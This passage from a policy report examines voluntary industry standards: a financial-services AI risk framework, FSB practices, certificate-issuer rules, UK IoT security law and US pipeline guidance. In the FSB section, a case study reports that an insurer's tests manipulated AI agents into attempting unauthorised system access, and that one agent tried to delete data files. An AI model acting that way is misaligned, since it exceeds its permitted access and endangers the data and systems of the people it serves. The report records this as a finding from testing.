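A firm starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The result depends on how much AI affects the business, how the firm has implemented AI, and how far it can scale the technology, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply, and Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists the number for each stage.

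| Stage | Control objectives | Increase on the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21 | |
| Minimal | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | 230 | 37 |

The largest increase comes at the first step, where a bank moving from "initial" to "minimal" takes on six times as many objectives, although its use of AI may have changed only slightly. Because the bank completes the questionnaire itself, it has a reason to choose the lower stage. Mastercard avoids this problem by sorting merchants by number of transactions, which it can count.

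Nothing requires a bank to adopt any of these objectives, but Schneider Downs, an advisory firm that sells help with the framework, calls them the "required" objectives, and American Banker wrote that the framework was "explicitly mandating" shutdown mechanisms. A compliance officer who reads such descriptions may reasonably conclude that ignoring the framework would be risky.

### From a principle to a test record

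NIST's framework has three levels, which it calls functions, categories and subcategories. CRI says the financial version adds a fourth, made up of control objectives with sample controls and the evidence that a firm should be able to show. The shutdown objective illustrates the descent from a general principle to something that an auditor can inspect:

1. One of NIST's four functions is "manage", which covers acting on the risks that an organisation has identified.
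2. A category within it concerns planning how to gain the benefits of AI systems while limiting the harm.
3. A subcategory asks for ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and for people with clear responsibility for doing so.
4. The financial framework turns this into an objective for the firm, which should design mechanisms to take an erratic system out of service quickly and in a controlled way.
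5. A hypothetical bank that uses an AI agent to block suspicious payments might meet the objective with a switch that sends all such payments back to human staff, and a rule that they must use it if wrongly blocked payments exceed a set level.
6. Its evidence might be the written procedure, the names of the staff who may use the switch, and a dated record of the last test.

An auditor could check the last item in a few minutes but, as with FIA's order limits, would struggle to tell whether the bank had set the trigger at a sensible level. Some other objectives are easier to verify. For example, the framework includes a central inventory of a firm's AI systems, which an examiner can compare with what the firm is running.

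CRI also mapped the AI framework to its cybersecurity Profile, so a bank that already uses the Profile can extend an existing assessment instead of starting a new one. But the framework's links to other texts can go out of date. KPMG lists the US supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk among the framework's main references, and the supervisors withdrew that guidance two months after the framework came out.

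### A request to the Financial Stability Board

CRI then tried to get the framework cited internationally. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and central banks, and its recommendations are not binding. In June 2026 the FSB published a consultation report on sound practices for adopting AI, with comments due by 22 July.

In its response to the consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) recommended that the FSB cite the framework in the final report's appendix, next to NIST's. It argued that firms needed a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls, and that the financial sector had already built one. A citation would also have raised the standing of a document CRI had helped to write. CRI also asked the FSB to accept that banks may be unable to show exactly how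 an advanced model reaches a decision. It wanted testing, monitoring and documentation to be the main ways of meeting the transparency objective, which would suit a framework built around documented controls.

Other parts of the industry worried more that the FSB's practices would become compulsory. GFMA (2026) asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive supervisory expectations. That concern was realistic. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), told clients that the practices were likely to influence supervisors even though they created no new international standards.

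The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026, with 12 voluntary practices, four on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI systems from selection to monitoring. In one case study, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks after the consultation. DIGIT does not mention CRI's framework, but a short news story could easily omit a reference in an appendix, so it is unconfirmed whether the FSB granted the request.

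### What the supervisors said about generative AI

Banks had been asking their supervisors for clarity on AI before the framework appeared. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that the existing guidance on model risk and outside suppliers should apply to AI, but that supervisors interpreted it inconsistently. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it.

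On 17 April 2026, eight weeks after the framework, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 model risk guidance. The new version is for all banks but is expected to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The agencies also said that they would not criticise a bank for not complying with the guidance, and that they planned to ask for information soon on how banks use AI.

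This left generative AI with no model risk guidance of its own from US bank supervisors. The 2011 guidance had not excluded it, since nobody was thinking about such systems at the time. A footnote that the software vendor Roval AI quotes in *SR 26-2 lands* leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools through their own risk management. *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out the risks of AI agents by themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn’t a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks need to govern them anyway.

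KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors may still criticise a bank when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. If an examiner found that a bank's AI assistant had exposed customer records, they could also rely on the binding security guidelines, whichever framework the bank had used.

None of the three agencies appears to have said publicly that its examiners use the AI framework. Examiners probably know about it because regulators co-sponsored it, and a bank may well show them its completed control matrix as evidence of good governance. The FFIEC's approach to cybersecurity tools suggests that examiners would treat the matrix as useful information without letting it limit their questions.

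### A route to a standard, or a replacement for rules

The main argument that the AI framework will become a de facto standard is the Profile's history. The industry wrote a detailed document, regulators took part in events about it, and banks learned that it was a safe choice. The AI framework started with more official support, because the Treasury launched it and regulators sat on the group behind it. It also has little competition, since the April guidance doesn't give US banks detailed controls for generative AI and NIST's framework is written for every industry.

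State regulators could add pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* warns firms that state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice even when federal oversight is less aggressive. New York's recognition of the Profile makes this plausible, but the warning is a prediction from a law firm that advises companies on compliance. No figures on the framework's uptake have appeared, and Treasury sponsorship does not show that banks have changed how they test or monitor AI.

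The other reading is that industry guidance is replacing supervisory rules. The regulators retired their own cybersecurity tool instead of updating it, and less than eight months later they left generative AI out of their model guidance, just after an industry-led framework had covered it. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) also supports this reading, reporting that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI. Limited capacity may also be a factor. An October 2025 FSB report, cited by Cybersecurity Dive, found that few regulators were overseeing financial firms' use of AI aggressively, in many cases because they lacked the staff or expertise.

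The evidence that voluntary guidance replaced regulation is weaker in cybersecurity than the sequence of events suggests. The retired tool was voluntary, so CRI's questionnaire replaced another questionnaire, not a rule. The binding security guidelines remained in force, and examiners still tested banks against them. If the Profile helps a bank comply with those guidelines at lower cost, and the bank answers the questions honestly, the public loses little from the change.

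Less binding law covers generative AI. Banks still have general duties to operate safely and protect customer data, but these do not specify how to test an AI agent before giving it access to accounts. The industry framework is close to being the only detailed US text on the subject for banks, and the firms that must follow it helped to choose its requirements. This does not prove that the framework pre-empted regulation. The agencies said they excluded generative AI because it was new, and no official seems to have cited the framework as a reason to leave the field alone. In the dispute over Reg AT, by contrast, a commissioner openly cited FIA's surveys.

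The agencies' promised request for information will give a better indication of how they intend to use the framework. They could use the answers to write supervisory guidance that borrows from the 230 objectives, as the CFTC borrowed from FIA's recommendations in 2013, or they could point banks to the framework without writing guidance of their own. They are already consulting on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, which the framework also covers. In November 2026 they extended the comment period on two proposed guidance documents by a month, according to the related news in ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The ABA, which co-authored two of the AI resources published alongside the framework, was among the groups that had asked for more time.

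## Website certificates: a consortium whose rules browsers enforce

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary consortium of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the Baseline Requirements for website certificates. Browsers would stop accepting certificates from a company that ignored these rules, whereas a bank can ignore the CRI Profile and stay in business. Anyone can collect certificates from public websites and test them, so researchers have measured implementation without relying on issuers' own reports.

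### One careless issuer

When someone opens a bank's website over HTTPS, the browser encrypts the traffic. Encryption is little use if a thief runs the server, so the browser also requires the site to present a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the site.

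Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers. It accepts a certificate if it can trace the signature back to a root certificate on that list, usually through an intermediate certificate that the issuer uses for everyday signing. Otherwise it shows the visitor a full-page warning.

Almost any trusted issuer can certify any website, as Delignat-Lavaud, Abadi and colleagues (2014) point out in *Web PKI*, a Microsoft Research study. Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful issuer, a criminal can still impersonate it with a false certificate from the most careless one. In 2011 attackers used a certificate for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users, according to Stark, Sleevi and colleagues in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that intruders had broken into, had signed the certificate. Browser makers removed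 DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers.

### How the rules became compulsory

The Forum has existed since 2005. By 2019 its members included 51 issuers and eight software companies, according to Serrano, Hadan and Camp in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*. The Forum published the Baseline Requirements in 2011, after a string of attacks on issuers, and applied them to certificates issued from 1 July 2012. The requirements set out what a certificate must contain, how strong its keys must be, how an issuer must check an applicant and how it must cancel a certificate that can no longer be trusted.

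The rules are still formally voluntary. Under the 3 December 2026 version of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, issuers need not follow them "unless and until" the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them. Browser makers have done so through root programmes, which determine which issuers their software trusts. Serrano and colleagues compared the programmes of Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla. All four required issuers to follow the Forum's rules and pass regular outside audits, and all could drop an issuer at their own discretion.

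Few websites will pay for a certificate that fails in a major browser, so an issuer has hardly any business without approval from the browsers' programmes. Asking issuers whether they follow the rules would reveal little, since they all have to say yes.

### Turning the rules into tests

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, measured implementation with a program called ZLint, which runs 220 automatic tests based on the Baseline Requirements and an older technical standard for certificates. One test, for example, checks that a certificate uses version 3 of the standard format, as the rules require. ZLint reports an error when a certificate breaks a "must" and a warning when it ignores a "should". Each test applies only to certificates issued once its clause had taken effect.

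The researchers ran ZLint on about 240 million certificates that browsers trusted or had once trusted.

| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 (part) | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

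The last column exaggerates the improvement because the total number of certificates grew 44-fold. The number of faulty certificates fell by 92 per cent, but even if issuers had made as many in 2017 as in 2012, the share would have dropped to about 0.3 per cent. Most of the growth came from a few large issuers with nearly perfect records, above all Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically. It had signed 37 million of the certificates valid in July 2017, and only 13 of those contained errors.

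Older faults were also still in circulation. Of the 61 million certificates valid that July, about 140,000 had errors, which works out at 0.23 per cent. (The paper's own table prints 0.02 per cent here, apparently by mistake.)

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues provide a better test of the rules themselves, because they compared the year before July 2012 with the year after, when Let's Encrypt did not yet exist. In their sample of 1.48 million certificates, the share lacking a required list of the site's names fell from 28 to 6.5 per cent, and the share with no statement of the issuer's policy fell from 28 to under 2 per cent. The share offering an online way to check for cancellation rose from 79 to almost 99 per cent.

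Yet only 0.39 per cent of certificates met every rule in the first year, and 0.73 per cent in the second. As with Verizon's figures for card security, one missing item was enough to fail. The researchers also judged each certificate together with the chain above it, and almost half of the root certificates, many of them years older than the rules, lacked a required field.

One practice that hardly changed was selling certificates for names that mean something only inside a private network, such as an office intranet. About 5 per cent of certificates covered such names. These certificates prove nothing about who is at the other end, because the same name can belong to a different machine in every office. The Forum had allowed issuers to keep selling them until October 2016, and they continued to do so.

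The rules applied to every trusted issuer at once, so there is no comparison group. The attacks of 2011 might have made issuers more careful even without the rules. But the biggest improvements were on specific items the new rules had just made compulsory, which general caution does not easily explain.

### The long tail

The average is good, but many issuers perform poorly. Kumar and colleagues found 618 organisations signing trusted certificates, and nearly half of them made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Thirty-seven made errors in more than 90 per cent. Most were tiny, and they tended to repeat one mistake. For instance, all 968 certificates from the food company Nestlé lacked the same policy field. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues had also found more violations among small issuers, especially government-controlled ones, and among issuers that delegated signing to other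 organisations.

A small issuer's mistakes would matter less if it could certify only its own sites. The technology allows such limits, but Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues found only 11 active intermediate certificates that used them, out of hundreds.

Some of the worst scores turned out to be wrong. ZLint had recorded errors in 99.8 per cent of the certificates of D-Trust, a German issuer. D-Trust and another issuer, Microsec, reported faults in the program to the researchers, and an erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates for them and several others. D-Trust could dispute its score because both the test and the certificates were public.

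### A well-formed certificate from an insecure issuer

ZLint examines only the finished certificate, so it cannot show whether the issuer checked that the applicant controlled the site or whether the issuer guards its own signing keys. An earlier draft of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* concedes that following the standards shows compliance but not necessarily security, although people in the field consider it a precondition for security.

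Serrano and colleagues looked at the problems that ZLint misses. They read more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and analysed 379 confirmed incidents dating mainly from 2008 to early 2019. Badly filled-in fields accounted for 39 per cent of the incidents. Only 12 incidents involved a rogue certificate, meaning one that could help someone impersonate a site. Seven of those resulted from inadequate checks on the applicant and two from poor security at the issuer, failures that can produce a certificate with every field filled in correctly.

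In a more extreme case in October 2026, a researcher reported that eight intermediate certificates belonging to the Indian issuer eMudhra had keys generated with almost no randomness. One secret key, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) warned that anyone could have used the keys to forge a certificate for any website. eMudhra blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026).

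Formal errors are still worth finding because a few are dangerous in themselves. In 2010 and 2011 an issuer under the South Korean government's root gave schools, universities and other organisations at least 1,580 certificates with a setting that marked each holder as an issuer. Some software could then have accepted a certificate that a school had signed for somebody else's site. A restriction higher up the chain should have prevented this, but Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues found programs that ignored it.

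Errors may also be a sign of wider mismanagement. Among the 16 largest organisations in Kumar and colleagues' data, five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to Symantec or WoSign, which both lost browser makers' trust. Because only two companies are involved, this pattern is suggestive at most. Kumar and colleagues found no such link among small issuers, partly because so many of them made errors in every certificate they issued and because people rarely discussed small issuers at all.

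Serrano and colleagues also found that reported incidents rose steeply over time, which they took as a sign of chronic difficulty among issuers. The rise probably reflects better detection by outsiders instead, since faulty certificates were becoming rarer while public records and automatic tests were spreading. More worryingly, in 52 of the 379 incidents, about 14 per cent, the issuer knowingly broke a rule for business reasons or for testing. Issuers reported only 67 of the incidents themselves, and in seven the main offender was an auditor.

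### Removal, and logs that anyone can read

Browser makers can penalise a certificate issuer by removing it from their trusted list, and they have done this to large companies. In 2017, after a long history of problems, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's four brands, which had signed more than 8 per cent of the certificates valid that July. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google took similar action against Entrust in 2024 after a series of compliance failures. By contrast, the association that runs Responsible Care expelled nobody in the 1990s.

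Removing an issuer overnight would break its customers' websites, so browser makers usually refuse its new certificates and let the old ones expire. An issuer can evade this by putting a false date on a new certificate. WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated signing method.

Public logs make backdating much harder. The system, called Certificate Transparency, began at Google, and most of Stark and colleagues' team worked there. It works like this:

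1. The issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, which are public records that the operator can add to but not alter without detection.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to publishing the certificate.
3. The issuer usually places the timestamps inside the certificate.
4. The browser checks them and rejects a certificate that has too few.
5. Site owners search the logs for certificates they never asked for, and researchers search them for errors.

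Chrome first applied the requirement in 2015 to a premium type of certificate, later to issuers that had made serious mistakes, and in July 2018 to every certificate issued after 30 April that year. Stark and colleagues found that over 60 per cent of encrypted web traffic already supported the logs, and that visitors rarely saw errors. The change was easier because issuers could do most of the work without involving site owners.

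Chrome used both tools against eMudhra. Google first blocked the eight weak keys through a list that Chrome updates without a restart. Within days eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global certificate business. The Chrome Root Program then wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that Chrome would also reject new certificates from the company's remaining root. Chrome would apply the cut-off of 16 November 2026 to the timestamp from the logs, not the date eMudhra wrote in the certificate.

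eMudhra lost that root because it had not shown that its other keys were safe, even though nobody had proved them weak. Browser makers and members of the public had put their questions to it on Mozilla's open bug tracker, where outsiders could see how it replied. Banks and card networks do not normally publish the reports that shops send them, which is one reason weak scanning services could go unnoticed.

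### Who decides how long a certificate lasts

The Forum's rules require two-thirds of voting issuers and a majority of voting browser makers to support any change, so on paper issuers can block a rule they dislike. The question of a certificate's maximum lifetime has tested whether they can do so in practice.

| Maximum lifetime | In force from | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | July 2012 | First Baseline Requirements |
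| 39 months | April 2015 | First Baseline Requirements |
| 825 days | March 2018 | Forum vote in 2017 |
| 398 days | September 2020 | Apple's own rule, after a failed Forum vote |
| 200 days | March 2026 | Forum vote in 2025 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | Forum vote in 2025 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | Forum vote in 2025 |

A certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it, which goes out of date. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues estimated that about 0.5 per cent of the certificates issued in 2011 for two years or more covered domains that had since changed hands, so a former owner might still be able to impersonate the site. Browsers can check whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate, but these checks are slow and often fail, whereas an expiry date always works.

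Issuers may also reuse an old check when they sign a new certificate, which lengthens the delay. Under the 2019 limits, an issuer could rely on a check for 825 days and then sign a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. Cutting both periods to 398 days reduces the maximum to just over two years. When the current timetable ends in 2029, issuers will be able to reuse a domain check for 10 days and sign certificates valid for 47, for a total of 57.

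In 2019 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed limiting certificates to about a year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers voted for the proposal, but it failed because issuers voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions. Early the next year Apple announced that, starting that September, its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. The Forum's rules still allowed issuers to sell longer ones, but those would not have worked on an iPhone, so the limit issuers had voted down came to apply to everyone.

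The next vote was on the reduction to 47 days, which Clint Wilson of Apple proposed with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. At least six issuers that had opposed the one-year limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the 47-day limit, and three other opponents from 2019 abstained.

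Some issuers may have changed their minds on the merits. Software that renews certificates automatically had become common, and the phased timetable gave customers four years to prepare. But issuers had also learned that voting no might not stop the browser makers. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence of how they would have voted if their veto had worked.

### The power of the browser makers

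Critics can fairly object that a handful of companies now govern a basic part of the internet. Because a certificate has to work in every popular browser, any major browser maker can tighten the rules for the whole web, but none can relax them alone. In early 2019, Chrome had about 68 per cent of desktop browsing and accepted a logged certificate only if at least one timestamp came from a log that Google ran. Serrano and colleagues warn that such concentration creates conflicts of interest.

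Site owners have little say in the Forum's rules because only issuers and browser makers vote. Owners will have to renew a 47-day certificate about eight times a year, and those who do it by hand risk an outage. Decisions made mostly by American companies can also affect a whole country's industry. Greig describes eMudhra as one of the only Indian root issuers that major browsers trusted.

Defenders can reply that making the consortium's votes final would be worse. Issuers earn money from site owners, while false certificates harm visitors. If the 2019 vote had been final, the firms subject to the rules would have vetoed a safeguard that every browser maker supported. Browser makers also face consequences if they go too far. Stark and colleagues found that people who met log-related errors in Chrome often bypassed the warning or switched to another browser.

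Public evidence is the stronger part of the reply, at least for removals. Anyone can retrieve a faulty certificate from the logs and test it again, so a browser maker would find it hard to hide that it had removed an issuer without cause. But the evidence does not give the issuer a way to appeal, and root programmes differ in openness. In Serrano and colleagues' comparison, only Mozilla discussed the admission of issuers in public.

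The logs are less help with general policy. They can show that a certificate has lasted too long, but not whether a 47-day limit is worth the extra work for millions of site owners. Browser makers have to weigh that themselves, sometimes quickly. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting issuers' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type, from 15 March 2027. This gives sites just over three months to replace certificates that depend on those keys.

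## Consumer devices and pipelines: two security codes that law replaced

Browser makers can enforce the CA/Browser Forum's rules because certificate issuers cannot do business without their approval. Companies that make smart doorbells or run fuel pipelines need no such approval. Industry bodies and governments both wrote voluntary cybersecurity guidance for these firms, and binding rules have since replaced part of it. The UK legislated on consumer devices after years of surveys showed that few manufacturers followed one of the most basic recommendations. The US government made pipeline cybersecurity compulsory less than three weeks after an attack cut off fuel supplies.

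### Who wrote the advice on connected devices

The consumer Internet of Things (IoT) includes internet-connected cameras, speakers, toys and door locks. Buyers cannot easily tell how secure these products are, and a manufacturer that neglects security may never bear the losses from an attack.

Industry published its advice first. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, issued IoT security guidelines in 2016. Its members can refuse devices that connect through their own networks, but not a light bulb that uses home Wi-Fi. The IoT Security Foundation, a non-profit that technology companies can join, also published guidance, including advice on vulnerability disclosure. In this process, an outsider who finds a security flaw reports it to the manufacturer, which ideally fixes it before anyone makes it public. The second release of the Foundation's *Vulnerability Disclosure Best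 Practice Guidelines* (2021) explains in 22 pages how to run this process. The Foundation could not penalise a manufacturer that ignored the guidelines.

The UK government published a Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security in October 2018. The first three of its 13 guidelines were for manufacturers to stop using default passwords, publish a contact for vulnerability reports and keep software updated. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments, developed the code into a technical specification in 2019 and into the European standard EN 303 645 in 2020. All three documents were voluntary.

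David Rogers, who runs the consultancy Copper Horse, both helped to draft the government's code and sat on the Foundation's board, as HiddenWires' *Consumer IoT companies aren’t meeting ‘Vulnerability Disclosure’ guidelines* noted. His firm also runs the survey that measures whether manufacturers follow the second guideline.

### A yearly check on manufacturers

The Foundation commissioned the first survey to learn how widely companies practised vulnerability disclosure, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *New IoTSF research identifies poor security practice of producers of connected products* (2018). Copper Horse has repeated it every year since. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, describe the method:

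1. The researchers keep a list of popular retailers in every region of the world.
2. They find each retailer's best-selling connected products and add the manufacturers to their dataset.
3. They remove firms that have closed or stopped selling connected devices.
4. They look online for a public way to report a security flaw to each manufacturer.

The survey in the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2022* (2023) does not rely on questionnaires, so manufacturers cannot exaggerate their answers. It measures implementation of one recommendation, and the Foundation treats a missing contact point as a warning that the others may have been neglected too. The Foundation has some interest in showing that its advice is needed, but Copper Horse publishes the whole dataset, so anyone can repeat the check.

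The last column of the table extends the straight line that best fits the results for 2018 to 2022, before the UK law took effect.

| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Trend from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 2019 | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| 2020 | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| 2021 | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 31.1% |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 39.7% |

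During the voluntary years the share of manufacturers publishing a contact rose by about 4.3 percentage points a year, a pace at which all of them would have done so by about 2039. This was slow for such an easy step, although dealing with the reports takes more work. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) used the 2019 result to argue for compulsory rules, which the UK government was already planning. When the 2021 edition showed a gain of only 2.7 points, the trade site The Internet of All Things also linked the slow voluntary uptake to the move towards regulation.

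The results depend heavily on which firms the researchers count. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call* checked 75 makers of popular connected devices and found that 72 per cent had an easily found security contact. Copper Horse includes many obscure brands that reach the bestseller lists of large online shops. It also tracks 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses, and 44 of them had a policy in 2025. These manufacturers may have done so much better because business customers can ask about security before they sign a contract, but the researchers chose the 48 and have not tested that explanation.

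### What the Act kept from the code

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. It covers products sold to UK consumers, wherever the manufacturer is based. The regulations under the Act turned three of the code's 13 guidelines into duties, but two of those duties omit part of the original guideline.

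| Topic | What the 2018 code recommended | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | No default passwords | Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user |
| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact and act on reports promptly | Publish a contact and say when the reporter will get an acknowledgement and updates |
| Software | Keep it updated | Publish the minimum period for which the product will get security updates |

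A manufacturer can therefore obey the law by promising updates for only a short period, as long as it publishes how long. It must tell people who report a flaw when to expect an answer, but these rules do not require it to fix the flaw. The government chose duties that an inspector can check from a website or a product's box. The other ten guidelines, such as encrypting communications, remain voluntary.

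EN 303 645 also gained some legal force through official recognition, because manufacturers can comply with the law by meeting the standard's matching clauses. The government wrote the first version, and a standards body then developed it.

### What changed when the law arrived

The share of manufacturers with a contact in 2025 was less than one point above the earlier trend. But the share had fallen to 24 per cent in 2023, when Copper Horse greatly expanded its list. Panesar, Neve and Rogers (2023) reported in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that 95 per cent of the newly added manufacturers did not practise vulnerability disclosure. Between 2023 and 2025 the share rose by 16.5 points, almost twice the earlier pace.

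Neither comparison isolates the effect of the law. Manufacturers knew by early 2020 that a UK law was likely, so the earlier trend was not purely voluntary. The survey is also global, and many of the firms may not sell in Britain. But part of the recent rise comes from changes to the list of firms. In 2025 Copper Horse removed 35 firms, hardly any of which had a policy, judging by its published counts. Their removal alone would have raised the share from 35.6 to about 38.5 per cent. Policies adopted by existing firms raised it further, to about 43 per cent, and the addition of 68 firms, only 16 of which had a policy, lowered it to 40.5.

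A stricter test gives better evidence that the law mattered. Since 2020 the researchers have also checked whether manufacturers give any timeline for dealing with reports, as the UK rules now require. The share with both a policy and a timeline more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, the year the duties took effect, and reached 27.7 per cent in 2025. Some manufacturers' new policies refer directly to the Act. A general trend towards better security does not easily explain why firms suddenly began adding the specific detail the law required.

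The Act also places duties on retailers, so shops provide another clue. The researchers check the makers of the most popular connected products at several large stores. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, they checked 15 manufacturers per shop in both 2024 and 2025, and the number with a policy rose from 37 of 45 to all 45, though some manufacturers were counted at more than one shop. The US figure rose from 45 to 78 per cent without an equivalent federal law, but much of that gain comes from shorter lists. Best Buy, for example, had 13 manufacturers with a policy in both years, but its list shrank from 23 manufacturers to 15.

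Nobody was responsible for keeping non-compliant products off sale under the voluntary code, but the Act gave large shops a legal reason to do so. Online marketplaces are harder to police. Six of the 15 popular manufacturers checked on Amazon UK in 2025 still had no policy, more than a year after the duties began. Among manufacturers based in Asia, the share with a policy rose only from 34.0 to 34.5 per cent, while in Europe it rose from 39.8 to 46.5 per cent. On Walmart's US website the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name, which would leave anyone who discovered a flaw with nobody to report it to and make it hard for a regulator to identify a company to fine.

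### Policies that nobody maintains

A published contact helps only if somebody reads the messages. Tefal printed the address of its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. The contact file of Life360, which makes Tile trackers, had expired almost three years earlier. HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for manufacturers, publishes how often its clients respond within its recommended times. The figure was 33 per cent for the barbecue maker Weber and 11 per cent for the fitness company Peloton. Some flaws take a long time to investigate, so a low figure does not prove neglect.

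Weber is one of the firms that appear to have written a policy because of the Act. The law got firms to publish something, but getting them to welcome reports is harder. Panesar and colleagues found that such new policies are often in the legal section of a website or can be found only through a search engine. Only 34 of the 491 manufacturers had the simple /security page that the Foundation's guidelines recommend.

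Publishing a policy does not always protect the people who use it. In 2018 a researcher followed the City of York Council's advertised procedure to report that its app exposed other users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence. The council later called the report "well intentioned".

None of these figures measure outcomes. The survey does not show whether manufacturers now fix flaws faster or whether criminals take over fewer devices. It also cannot show whether firms have improved the passwords on their products, because the researchers examine websites, not products.

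Other governments have used the same material. Australia's rules for smart devices made from 4 March 2026 match the UK's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, covers nearly all products with digital elements and requires a coordinated disclosure policy. Its details depend on new European standards, and Panesar and colleagues disliked an early draft of the one on handling vulnerabilities. They thought it had been written without input from security researchers, and it let manufacturers offer an ordinary customer service address as the contact for reports, which had been disastrous for researchers in the past. A standard that supports a law can therefore be weaker on some points than the voluntary guidance before it.

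### Pipelines: guidelines with an unused power behind them

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the main trade association of the US oil and gas industry and has about 600 members. According to Midstream Business, the API first published Standard 1164 in 2004, in response to the September 2001 terrorist attacks. The standard covered the control systems that operators use to monitor and run pipelines remotely.

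The government had separate guidelines, and *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes their history. The Department of Transportation issued the first in 2002. TSA later became responsible for pipeline security, rewrote the guidelines in 2010 and 2011 with the help of industry associations, and added a section on protecting computer systems in 2018. TSA staff also visited operators that agreed to a review, completing about 260 reviews of company security from 2003 onwards, or roughly a dozen a year, and about 800 reviews of individual facilities from 2009.

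Unlike the British government in 2018, TSA already had the power to make its advice compulsory. A 2007 statute allowed it to issue binding pipeline security regulations and penalise operators that broke them, but TSA did not propose any under that law until 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, TSA and the industry both said at the time that regulation was unnecessary because operators had already set up security programmes voluntarily. TSA also told Congress that cyber threats were emerging "much faster than the Government's ability to write regulations".

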